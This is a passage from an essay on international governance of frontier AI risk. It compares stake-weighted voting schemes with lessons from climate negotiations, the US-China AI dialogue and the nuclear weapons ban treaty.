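Suppose the world consists of three states. Magna has 1 billion people and all the frontier developers, Media has 100 million, and Parva has 1 million. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle concerns individuals, so each state's weight is the sum of its people's stakes.

In the first case, an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. In the second, it would wreck only the highly digitised economies of Magna and Media. Most Parvans farm and pay in cash. The third case covers only the cost of a pause, which is $500 for each Magnan, $50 for each Median and $5 for each Parvan.

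| Basis for the votes | Magna | Media | Parva |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Extinction | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Collapse of digitised economies only | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Cost of a pause, in dollars | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| Cost of a pause, as a share of income | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The extinction row disproves the claim that people in small states have little at stake, since a Parvan has one life to lose, as a Magnan does. But the same row counts against giving each state one vote. A Parvan would then have 1,000 times as much voting weight as a Magnan, and Media and Parva could together outvote Magna with 9.2% of the world's people. Sovereign equality might still justify such a system.

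Weighting votes by population wouldn't put the frontier states in charge either. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%. On a question of extinction, the United States would have a much larger share of the vote than one in 193, but India would have about four times the American share, so the official in Washington who appealed to stakes may not like the result.

The second case gives the objection more support. The disaster would not reach Parva, so Parva has no direct stake in it and, under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, should have no vote on how to prevent it. With one vote per state, however, Parva could cast the deciding vote when the two countries that would suffer disagree. Parva's lack of a direct stake has nothing to do with its size. If it were as digitised as Estonia, its share would again be 0.1%. Even if it used cash, it would have some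 stake if it sold most of its crops to Magna.

Much of the apparent strength of Magna's case comes from counting the costs of a pause in dollars. Suppose the average income is $100,000 in Magna, $10,000 in Media and $1,000 in Parva. Each person would then lose half a per cent of a year's income. If equal percentage losses hurt people equally, everyone has the same stake, and each state has the same weight as it did for extinction. Magna still has over 90% of the total weight because most people live there.

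A real vote on a pause would involve both danger and cost. Suppose the pause would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If we value each life at an arbitrary $1 million, removing that risk is worth $100 to each person. A Magnan would still be $400 worse off with the pause, while a Median would be $50 better off and a Parvan $95 better off. Magnans would lose $400 billion and everyone else would gain about $5.1 billion, so a weighted vote would reject the pause. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000, removing it would be worth $1,000 to each person, so Magnans would gain as well and nobody would have a reason to oppose the pause.

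At 1 in 2,000, the danger and the cost each amount to $500 for a Magnan and cancel out exactly. The formula therefore gives her no stake and no vote, although one option might kill her and the other would certainly cost her money. That is acceptable if a vote is only a way to find the best total outcome, but much harder to accept if people are owed a say out of respect, which is another of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasons for the principle.

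The numbers also depend on whose estimate of the risk is used. If Magna's developers put it at 1 in a million, then by that estimate the pause is worth only $1 to each person, and even Parvans would lose from it. The three states can't work out their weights until they agree on the risk, which may be what they were arguing about.

One way round this is to measure stakes less finely. The political theorist Laura Valentini claims that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate decisions than people in Britain. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, replies that Bangladeshis may want a lower limit on warming, but both peoples have a roughly equal long-term interest in what the limit should be. His reply is doubtful for the climate, because a hotter summer is a smaller loss than a flooded home, but more convincing for extinction, which would be equally bad for everyone.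 Each person would then get equal weight, without anyone having to calculate who gains or loses from a particular pause.

### When 90.8% of the votes is all of the power

Proportional weights may still leave some people with no power. Under majority rule, a state with 90.8% of the votes always wins, so Media's 9.1% gives it no more power than Parva's 0.1% gives Parva. Abizadeh points out more generally, in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, that a voter's power is not simply proportional to the vote's formal weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognize this and say the difference matters little in large electorates, but it matters a great deal when only three delegates vote.

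Suppose 54% of Magnans oppose a pause and everyone in the other two states supports it. If individuals vote, the pause wins by 561 million to 540 million. If Magna's delegate casts all of Magna's votes against it, the pause loses, and the 460 million Magnans who wanted it are counted as opposing it.

Some theorists would therefore give large states less than their full proportional weight. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) finds that a delegate's weight should follow the square root of the population if people's preferences don't depend on where they live. That would give Magna 74.2% of the weight, Media 23.5% and Parva 2.3%, so Magna would still win every vote. The paper also finds that plain proportionality quickly becomes fairer if opinion divides along national lines, as it probably would over a pause that hurts one country far more than the others.

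In *The Perversity of Weighted Voting*, Wodak (2024) raises a different worry about weighting representatives' votes by population. He finds that such systems can violate two basic conditions, monotonicity (extra support shouldn't make an option lose) and participation (people shouldn't do worse by voting). So anyone who rejects "one state, one vote" because it treats people unequally still has to find a system that treats them better.

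### Equal voice with unequal votes

States can speak in debate even if these questions remain unsettled. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention Christiano's proposal that all options should get an equal hearing in debate before a vote. They treat it as essentially independent of their own principle and say a group could combine it with almost any way of dividing votes. For example, Parva's delegate could speak for as long as Magna's and then cast 0.1% of the votes.

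Giving states equal speaking time is less unfair than giving them equal votes, even though each Parvan would get 1,000 times as much of it as each Magnan. The number of votes decides an outcome, whereas an argument only has to be made once. If Parva's health minister explains that the country has four ventilators, Magna's delegate doesn't need to hear it from a million Parvans. Parva's vote can also cancel one of Magna's, which a speech can't do. The main drawback is the time the speeches would take. If all 193 UN members spoke for five minutes each, they would need about 16 hours, most of a two-day meeting.

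Parva might sometimes win the argument and so have far more influence than its 0.1% suggests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not object. They apply proportionality to formal power and to illegitimate influence such as threats and bribes, but accept that people who give good reasons will have more influence. Any Magnans the minister persuades still cast their own votes.

Voters could also weigh other people's stakes while they listen. *Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca, 2025) examines a system in which citizens first make claims based partly on their own interests, then judge everyone's claims, giving more weight to the people most affected. Formal votes needn't change. A Magnan delegate who judged this way would count a Parvan death as heavily as a Magnan one. But he may also have $500 billion of his country's money to protect, and Parva would have no way to make him judge fairly.

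So an equal voice gives Parvans less than the proportionality principle promises them, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey want everyone with a stake to have some formal power. But it does answer the official in Washington, who has a good argument against giving Barbados the same vote as the United States but a poor one for refusing to hear Barbados at all. A forum on digital payment security might reasonably leave out a country that hardly uses digital payments, but a forum on frontier AI has to consider dangers that could reach every country.

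## What climate diplomacy shows about a voice for the most exposed

Tuvalu, unlike the imaginary Parva, is a real country of about 11,000 people on nine low coral islands in the Pacific. Its land averages about two metres above the sea, and the sea is rising. Tuvaluans have done almost nothing to cause this. For decades their government has had a seat in the UN climate talks formally equal to those of the United States and China. The talks are the longest test so far of the idea that people who bear a harm they didn't cause should help to govern it.

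Many poorer countries are in a similar position. Lane's *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change* cites figures showing that a billion people in the poorest countries produced less than 1% of the world's carbon emissions in 2011. The United States and the 28 countries then in the European Union produced just under half of all carbon emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 1870 and 2015. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* mentions a "triple injustice", in which the people who contributed least to climate change suffer most from it and are sometimes also harmed by the response, as when a dam for clean electricity floods their village.

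### Fair talks and fair shares

Most arguments about climate justice concern how to share the burden, such as how fast each country should cut its emissions and who should pay. Procedural climate justice concerns how states reach those decisions, including who takes part and whether they can influence the result. The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished these questions in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). He asked how to share fairly the cost of preventing warming, the cost of coping with the warming that isn't prevented, and the right to emit. He also asked how wealth would have to be distributed for states to bargain fairly over these matters. Wealth affects bargaining because a government that urgently needs a loan from a richer country can't press that country very hard about emissions from its power stations.

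This makes fair talks harder to achieve than simply giving every state an equal seat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes integrationism, a view associated with the philosopher Simon Caney, which holds that nobody can work out climate justice separately from justice in general. On this view, anyone deciding who should pay has to appeal to wider values, such as a right to a decent standard of living. If the same is true of bargaining, climate talks may not be fair until the world is fairer, which may be too late for Tuvalu.

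Tomlinson (2015), in *Procedural Justice in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, suggests a way to start sooner. He thinks reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to divide the costs, but may accept a division they dislike if they reached it through a fair procedure. Shue is more hopeful that people can agree about fairness itself, since people everywhere understand what it means to ask whether an arrangement is biased. Both could be right. Two farmers, for example, can agree that a judge who took a bribe was biased and still disagree about where the boundary between their fields should run.

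Tomlinson wants every state to have equal status and an equal opportunity to influence decisions. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, doubt that Malta should have as much opportunity as Nigeria, which has several hundred times as many people. They ask only that each state have enough opportunity, and they try to define "enough" in practice. At the 2014 conference in Lima, an observer counted at least 17 meetings at once. The final session of the 2019 Madrid conference overran by more than 40 hours. Klöck and colleagues estimate that a country needs about 15 delegates to follow the negotiations and still give them time to sleep. Between 2015 and 2023, 31 countries sent fewer than that on average, and 105 sent 15 or fewer at least once. A UN trust fund pays for two or three delegates from each poorer country.

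Head counts can mislead, as Klöck and colleagues admit, because official lists include security guards and even oil company staff. Tuvalu sent an average of 26 people, about one in every 420 of its inhabitants. An American delegation in the same proportion to population would have more than 800,000 members. The Democratic Republic of the Congo averaged 298 delegates, but few would say it dominates the talks.

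### How 1.5 °C got into the Paris Agreement

Small islands dealt with the shortage of people by working together through the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which they founded in 1990. Its 39 members, including Tuvalu, Vanuatu and Barbados, together produce less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Members can share out the meetings, so an expert from Samoa may speak for islands that have nobody in the room. But Klöck and colleagues point out that a coalition's position is a compromise and may be some way from what each member wants.

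By 2009 the largest economies had settled on a global warming limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) replied that 2 °C would make some of its members uninhabitable, and campaigned for 1.5 °C under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". The Copenhagen summit that year chose 2 °C but promised to consider the lower figure later. In 2015 a formal review reported that 2 °C was not a safe level of warming.

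In Paris that December, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a coalition of rich and poor countries that came to include the European Union and the United States. The resulting Paris Agreement commits its parties to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. In return, the islands accepted a statement by the conference, made at American insistence, that the agreement's article on climate losses gives nobody a basis for claiming liability or compensation.

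The official in Washington from the previous section might have distrusted this campaign, because governments with almost no emissions to cut would give up little by demanding a very strict limit. But in 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that 2 °C of warming would destroy nearly all warm-water coral reefs, while 1.5 °C might spare between a tenth and a third of them. It also found that staying within 1.5 °C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by nearly half by 2030. The islands were right about the harm, though this does not settle how much other countries should pay to avoid it.

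### What happened to emissions

AOSIS had much less influence over how much countries emitted. Burning fossil fuels released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, about 35 billion in 2015 and about 38 billion in 2024. That year was also the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. In September 2026, Guterres complained that emissions were still rising when they should be plummeting, and scientists now expect the world to pass the Paris limit at least temporarily (allAfrica, 2026). Guterres called a breach nearly certain (The Korea Times, *UN chief says power has polarized the world*, 2026).

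UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that the world would warm by more than 2.5 °C this century even if governments carried out their current plans in full, according to masquenoticiasblog's *O actuamos o nos asamos* (2026). The blog is unsigned, but the UN's environment agency had given a similar range, 2.3–2.5 °C, a year earlier.

This is still an improvement on 2015, when Tomlinson wrote that warming could exceed 4 °C by the end of the century on the trends of the time. The comparison overstates governments' progress, because it sets their actions then against their promises now. Solar and wind power have also become so cheap that many countries would have built them whatever the treaty said. AOSIS probably deserves some credit, since many governments took their target of net zero emissions by 2050 from the IPCC's work on 1.5 °C. But nobody can say how much carbon dioxide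 the 1.5 °C goal in the Paris Agreement has prevented.

The Paris Agreement sets a temperature limit for the world but lets each state choose its own emissions cuts. If the pledged cuts are too small to meet the limit, no particular state has broken it. A state can also leave, as the United States has done under Trump. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) could therefore get nearly every government to accept the limit without getting any of them to close a coal plant.

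The record on money is similar. In 1991 Vanuatu, speaking for AOSIS, proposed an insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for losses from rising seas. States did not agree to set up a fund for climate losses until 2022. According to masquenoticiasblog, the fund has received about $600 million, which Guterres compared with about 14 hours of profits at the nine largest oil companies.

### Why one country can hold up the talks

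The climate talks run on consensus largely because states never agreed on how to vote. The 1992 climate convention required its parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. The draft rules would have allowed some majority votes, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected, and rich donors didn't want recipients to outvote them on how much to give. The parties have applied the draft rules ever since, except the one on voting. Adopting a voting rule would require consensus, so any state that benefits from not having one can block it.

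Tomlinson blames the consensus rule for decades of weak agreements, because it lets one country block what all the others support. But a majority vote would not have reduced emissions if the outvoted countries had ignored it or left. A consensus at least shows that the large emitters have not openly rejected a text.

The 2009 Copenhagen summit shows how this worked at its worst. On the last day, President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the core of a deal, and fewer than 30 governments completed it. The Danish chair then presented it to the other delegations in the middle of the night and gave them an hour to consider it. A Venezuelan delegate, who had cut her hand banging on the table for attention, asked whether a country had to bleed before it could speak. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela were among those that refused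 to accept the text. The conference could only "take note" of the deal, which left it with no formal standing.

The exposed states disagreed about whether a weak deal was better than none, so this was not simply a dispute between the exposed and the powerful. The Maldives, which is about as low as Tuvalu, had helped to draft the text and begged the others to accept it. Grenada, which then chaired AOSIS, had also been in the small group that drafted it. Two of the objectors, Venezuela and Sudan, exported oil. The objectors still had a good complaint about the procedure, since most of the world had played no part in writing the deal.

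The damage was also smaller than it looked that morning. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with the deal, and the next conference, in Cancún in 2010, put most of the deal's contents into an official agreement. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, chaired that conference and consulted delegations much more openly. This time only Bolivia objected. Its delegate said the pledges were so weak that the world could warm by more than 4 °C. Espinosa replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto. She noted his objection and declared the text adopted.

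Her ruling resembles one that medieval lawyers reached. Lane describes how courts trying to apply the maxim "what touches all must be approved by all" found that people could stall a case by staying away, sometimes on crusade. The English jurist Bracton therefore preferred a weaker version that required only summoning everyone affected to a hearing. Bolivia had attended and spoken, so it had a voice in this sense, although the others went ahead without its approval.

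But a rule that depends on the chair's judgement can also fail the people it ought to protect. In Dubai in 2023, the chair declared the main agreement adopted while the AOSIS delegates were still outside the room discussing whether to accept it, so they couldn't object. When they came in, Samoa's delegate complained on behalf of AOSIS. The other delegates gave her a standing ovation but didn't change the text.

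A chair who overrules a powerful state also risks disrupting later talks. In Doha in 2012, the chair pushed through a decision over Russia's objections. At the next meeting, in Bonn, Russia and two of its neighbours refused to approve the agenda of one of the main negotiating groups, so the group lost its entire two-week session.

### Obstruction by states with a lot to lose

The most persistent obstruction has come from oil exporters. From the 1990s they demanded help with the income they would lose if other countries burned less oil, and Saudi Arabia often held up talks on aid to vulnerable countries until talks on this demand progressed too. In 2018 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, which the Paris conference had requested.

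These governments have a lot at stake. Oil provides more than half of the Saudi government's revenue, and an agreement that worked would eventually take most of it away. The states with the least to lose from emissions cuts mostly asked for faster ones, so the climate talks give little support to the worry that states with nothing to lose will obstruct the rest. But this is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that the main obstructors in talks on frontier AI would be the states with the most money invested in it.

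A state may also earn money from the cause of a harm it is exposed to. Nigeria exports oil, and Lagos is a low-lying coastal city. Nigeria abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on a climate resolution in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*. The nurse in Lagos might well have voted for it. A government that hopes to host data centres could be just as reluctant to speak for her on AI.

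### Vanuatu goes to court

Some islanders concluded that they needed a forum where exporters couldn't block them. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu proposed asking the International Court of Justice what states owe one another on the climate. An individual state can't request an advisory opinion from the court, but the UN General Assembly can. Palau had tried to win the Assembly's support several years earlier and failed. Vanuatu took up the students' idea and recruited more than 130 governments as co-sponsors, and in March 2023 the Assembly made the request without any state formally objecting. *UN General Assembly votes to seek world court's opinion* (2023), from the Pacific regional news agency PINA, presented the request as a quest for "bolder" climate action.

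Governments may have agreed so readily because asking a question did not commit them to anything. *Climate justice and informal representation* describes the usual approach to representation as "formal" and concerned with access to negotiations and lawmaking.

 The students had neither, and nobody had elected them, but the idea that reached the Court was theirs.

The Court heard 96 states and gave its opinion in July 2025. All 15 judges agreed that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases. These duties come partly from treaties and partly from the general no-harm duty, so a state can't escape all of them by leaving the Paris Agreement. The Court said that a state's national pledge must reflect the highest ambition the state can manage. A state that fails to take proper care, for example by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing new oil exploration, may be breaking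 international law. It might then have to stop, and also pay for the damage if the injured state can show a sufficient causal link.

The judges also treated 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal the parties had agreed on, relying on the Paris text and later conference decisions. The wording AOSIS had fought for thus became part of a legal standard, though it had not kept temperatures down. The opinion is not binding, but judges in several countries have already cited it, according to The Indian Express.

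Vanuatu then asked the General Assembly to act on the opinion. Its first draft demanded full compensation for climate damage, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). The US government urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, according to an Associated Press report cited in The Nation Thailand's *Historic UN vote backs World Court climate ruling*. Vanuatu persisted, and after several proposed amendments the Assembly adopted a text on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The opponents were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen (allAfrica, 2026).

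The same opinion had made no significant impact at the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, six months before, according to The Indian Express. Saudi Arabia called any mention of it in the final texts a "red, red line". Saudi Arabia opposed the opinion in both places, but the Belém talks ran on consensus, while in New York it had one vote among 193. But the majority in New York could not make Saudi Arabia do anything. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* expects the resolution to encourage further action and help people who bring climate cases, so the resolution's effects may depend on national courts.

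In September the Assembly also pledged to help countries threatened by rising seas (Gearino, 2026, *Climate Crisis Is No Longer a ‘Distant Warning,’ UN Leader Says*). By mid-October, PINA was reporting that Pacific nations thought the UN's declaration on sea-level rise fell short.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In his last September address to the General Assembly, Guterres said that climate change and AI were "chapters of the same story, the story of power", and that developing countries should have an equal voice in both, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). A week earlier he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Trump dismissed warnings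 about both AI and climate change, telling the Assembly that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same ones who exaggerated global warming.

Guterres also urged rivals in AI to manage their shared risks as the Cold War rivals had, The Korea Times reports. His two comparisons suggest negotiations with different participants. Nearly every state takes part in the climate talks. But Washington and Moscow settled the main limits on their nuclear weapons between themselves, even though a nuclear war would have killed people everywhere.

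The case for giving outsiders a voice is in one way stronger for AI than for the climate, because fewer countries contribute to the danger. Every country emits some greenhouse gas, and AOSIS itself includes Trinidad and Tobago, which exports natural gas, whereas hardly any country hosts a frontier developer. But one of Lane's two arguments for applying the all-affected principle to the climate does not apply to AI. She argues that everyone has a moral right to a fair share of the carbon that the world can safely emit, and that rich countries have used up part of other people's shares. A company that trains a model in California doesn't similarly use up something that belonged to Malawi. Lane's other argument, that people have a right not to have others unjustly impose harm or the risk of it on them, applies to both AI and the climate.

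Climate change also harms countries less evenly than extinction from AI would. A metre of sea-level rise could make much of Tuvalu uninhabitable while Switzerland stays dry, so Tuvaluans had reason to press for a limit on warming that the Swiss might have overlooked. Extinction would spare nobody, so a US government that protected its own people from it would protect Nigerians as well, which weakens the case for a separate Nigerian voice. But Americans stand to gain more of the profits from AI, so they might accept a risk that Nigerians would refuse. Smaller AI catastrophes would harm some countries more than others, and an American inspector is unlikely to know how long a hospital in Lagos can run without the payment network.

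AOSIS also had a kind of evidence that campaigners on AI lack. Scientists could measure the temperature, estimate what each extra half degree would do and say roughly how much carbon the world could still emit. That let small countries with few experts campaign for a single number, 1.5 °C. There is no agreed measure of catastrophic AI risk, let alone a safe limit for it, so a government that wants stricter rules has no obvious equivalent to demand. Better evidence would help, but the climate record suggests it would not be enough, because emissions kept rising long after the basic science was settled.

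The slowness of climate diplomacy is a more serious problem. AOSIS needed 25 years to get its warming limit into a treaty, and the students' proposal took six years to produce an opinion. When Guterres spoke in September 2026, ChatGPT was less than four years old. Climate diplomacy can also recover from some failures, because 1.6 °C of warming is still better than 1.7 °C, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to try again. Exposed states would therefore need arrangements already in place to give them information and a hearing before developers took a dangerous step.

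The last difference is how many states have to cooperate. The allAfrica report puts the G20's share of global emissions at around 80%, and even if the United States and China stopped emitting, more than half of global emissions would continue. This is partly why Tomlinson thinks only a forum with universal membership can deal with the climate. If the same two countries stopped training frontier models, most frontier development would stop. An agreement between them might be enough for now, although that would change if many more countries could build such models.

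So a universal forum is less necessary for controlling AI than for controlling emissions, and the argument for one has to rest more heavily on what developers and their governments owe to the people they endanger. There is also less reason for such a forum to wait for consensus, as the climate talks do. The climate talks needed Saudi Arabia because it produces so much oil. A rule on testing frontier models could work even if Saudi Arabia or Barbados didn't agree to it, as long as the United States and China did. Barbados could still attend, object and demand an answer, as Bolivia did in Cancún.

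## The objection that a voice without capability is symbolic

Barbados could attend a meeting, object and get an answer, and a Californian company could still train exactly the model it had planned. Critics call a voice like this symbolic, which can mean that it can't change the decision, that the speaker lacks the expertise to assess the plans, or that it gives the decision-maker a defence against later complaints. Suppose a hospital invites patients to comment on its plans for a new wing after the builders have poured the foundations. The patients' comments won't change the layout, most patients can't read the engineering drawings, and the hospital can answer any later complaint by saying it consulted them.

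Each complaint applies to AI. States without frontier AI lack power over what developers build. They also lack the knowledge to judge technical questions, such as whether a company's safety test would have caught a dangerous model. By taking part, they may lend their approval to decisions others have already made, which could leave them worse off than if they had stayed out. The complaints need different remedies, because a state could hire excellent scientists and still have no power. Better scientists would also make its approval more valuable to a developer.

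### The line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the two main frontier states showed how little they needed other states by negotiating directly on AI. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, talked for about eight hours in New York, partly about how to notify each other of AI incidents. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, in Washington, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, approved a continuing arrangement.

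The United States and China have announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term AI. Neither announcement defines an incident. The Tribune points out that the nuclear hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

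Experts have had to guess what the channel will cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents during research. Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report incidents so that it has information to share.

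If an American AI agent shut down the nurse's hospital in Lagos, nothing in the announcements would oblige Washington to tell Nigeria. The arrangement leaves out the other 191 UN members, including some that will soon depend heavily on the two countries' products. Southeast Asian countries are preparing to use American and Chinese frontier systems in finance, public administration and critical infrastructure, but The Jakarta Post complains that they have no part in the arrangement.

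The next exchange was due by November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he instead announced afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The written statements did not mention this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough.

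United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had scheduled a separate round of the dialogue for 27 November. Whether that round went ahead is unconfirmed, so for now the Shenzhen meeting is the better guide to what the arrangement can produce.

The episode is strong evidence that other states lack power. The United States and China chose the topics, the officials and the timetable, and the nearest thing to a worldwide rule on military AI came from a private conversation between their leaders. But the episode also suggests that capability doesn't guarantee much. Both countries have ample capability, and so far they have a hotline but no agreement on when to use it. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

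The excluded states have at least not approved any of this. A commentary from a Chinese state media account, republished in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, even called for more countries to be heard, though it listed this last, after agreement on risk grades and notification rules.

### A treaty made by states without the weapons

In 2017 states without nuclear weapons wrote a treaty to ban them without waiting for the nuclear powers. Their reasoning was close to the all-affected principle. According to the preamble of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the effects of a nuclear explosion would cross borders, so the danger concerns the security of all humanity. No nuclear-armed state attended the UN conference that adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

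The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021. It bans its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it requires help for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*). When the first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states were missing: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. So were the countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, including NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*,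 2026).

The nuclear powers argue that the treaty achieves nothing. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to join, and that a ban which ignored the reasons for nuclear deterrence could not eliminate a single weapon. They have been right so far about the number of weapons. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the total is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The reduction from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s came mainly from decisions made in Washington and Moscow long before the ban. Eleven days before the conference opened, the United States, Russia and China announced their own dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Okaz's *البيت الأبيض*.

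Supporters reply that the treaty works more slowly, by making the weapons less respectable, as earlier bans did with landmines and cluster bombs. There is some evidence for this. In January 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons because attitudes had changed at home and abroad. It is hard to say how much of that change came from the treaty, especially as the Netherlands had voted against it.

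The treaty also gives people harmed by nuclear weapons a place to be heard. In 1953 British nuclear tests in South Australia blinded Yami Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu man. His daughter Karina told Democracy Now! during the conference that her people still feel the effects. Her own government hasn't joined the treaty. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reports that the parties are also working on how to verify disarmament. They can prepare for that without owning a warhead.

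The ban therefore supports the complaint about power, since there is no sign that it has reduced any arsenal. But it counts against the worry about approval, because 122 states used their own forum to publicly reject the nuclear powers' arrangements. States are more likely to lend approval by accident in a forum where someone else writes the summary. A small state that joins such a forum can protect itself by insisting that its objections appear in the record.

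### What a voice can do without power

One reply to the objection is that being heard matters even when it changes nothing. A judge with overwhelming evidence of a man's guilt would still wrong him by passing sentence without letting him speak. Similarly, leaving Nigeria out of a discussion of how Nigerians might die treats their lives as somebody else's business. This is a reason to give Nigeria a seat, but it can hardly be the seat's main purpose, because Nigeria gains little from speaking if nobody listens.

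A better reply is that a duty to answer exposes bad reasons. A developer might tell its investors that it skipped a month of testing because a rival was about to launch, but it would find it harder to give that reason to the health minister of a country with four ventilators. The political theorist Jon Elster called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy. People who have to argue in public must at least pretend to care about others, and the pretence limits what they can do. The Shenzhen understanding includes no such duty, so nobody outside the two governments can make them say what counts as a "major" military operation.

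But a duty to answer influences only those who care how their answers sound. Trump openly opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted by VOA), so an American delegate might not bother to look for a better reason. Companies may care more, because they need to keep customers and staff. No international forum currently obliges the United States or companies to reply.

A voice can also influence what powerful states discuss. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. India had no bomb and no way to stop other countries from testing theirs. Nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. They had their own reasons, including the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, but they gave up the tests that spread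 the most fallout over other countries and kept the ones that worried outsiders least. The small island states' campaign to limit warming to 1.5 °C likewise changed the official climate goal.

The equivalent for AI may be influence over definitions. The Tribune urges India to influence what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle it between themselves. If "incident" means only harm to the United States or China, for example, the Medicare breach wouldn't count. The difficulty, as with the climate talks, is time.

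### What other states control

Frontier developers depend on other countries in ways that nuclear arsenals do not. They need chips, data center sites and access to foreign markets. This gives some non-frontier states leverage, because they can withhold one of these until a developer or its government changes course.

The source of influence people mention most is the market. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, many companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and then used the same systems elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe a disagreement about whether AI rules could have the same effect. Sceptics say a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork in Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself,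 and that adapting a model for each market would cost too much. So a large market can probably make models safer elsewhere only if its rules require changes to the model. In July 2026 the EU was the only one of the twenty jurisdictions that imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and it had repeatedly delayed parts of its AI law.

Barbados is too small a market to worry a developer, but like any state it can refuse permission to deploy a model in its hospitals, banks and ministries. Some governments plan to attach conditions to such permission. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that the study found, so the nurse's government may soon have something to bargain with. But refusing permission does not protect a state from harm that starts abroad, like the Medicare breach.

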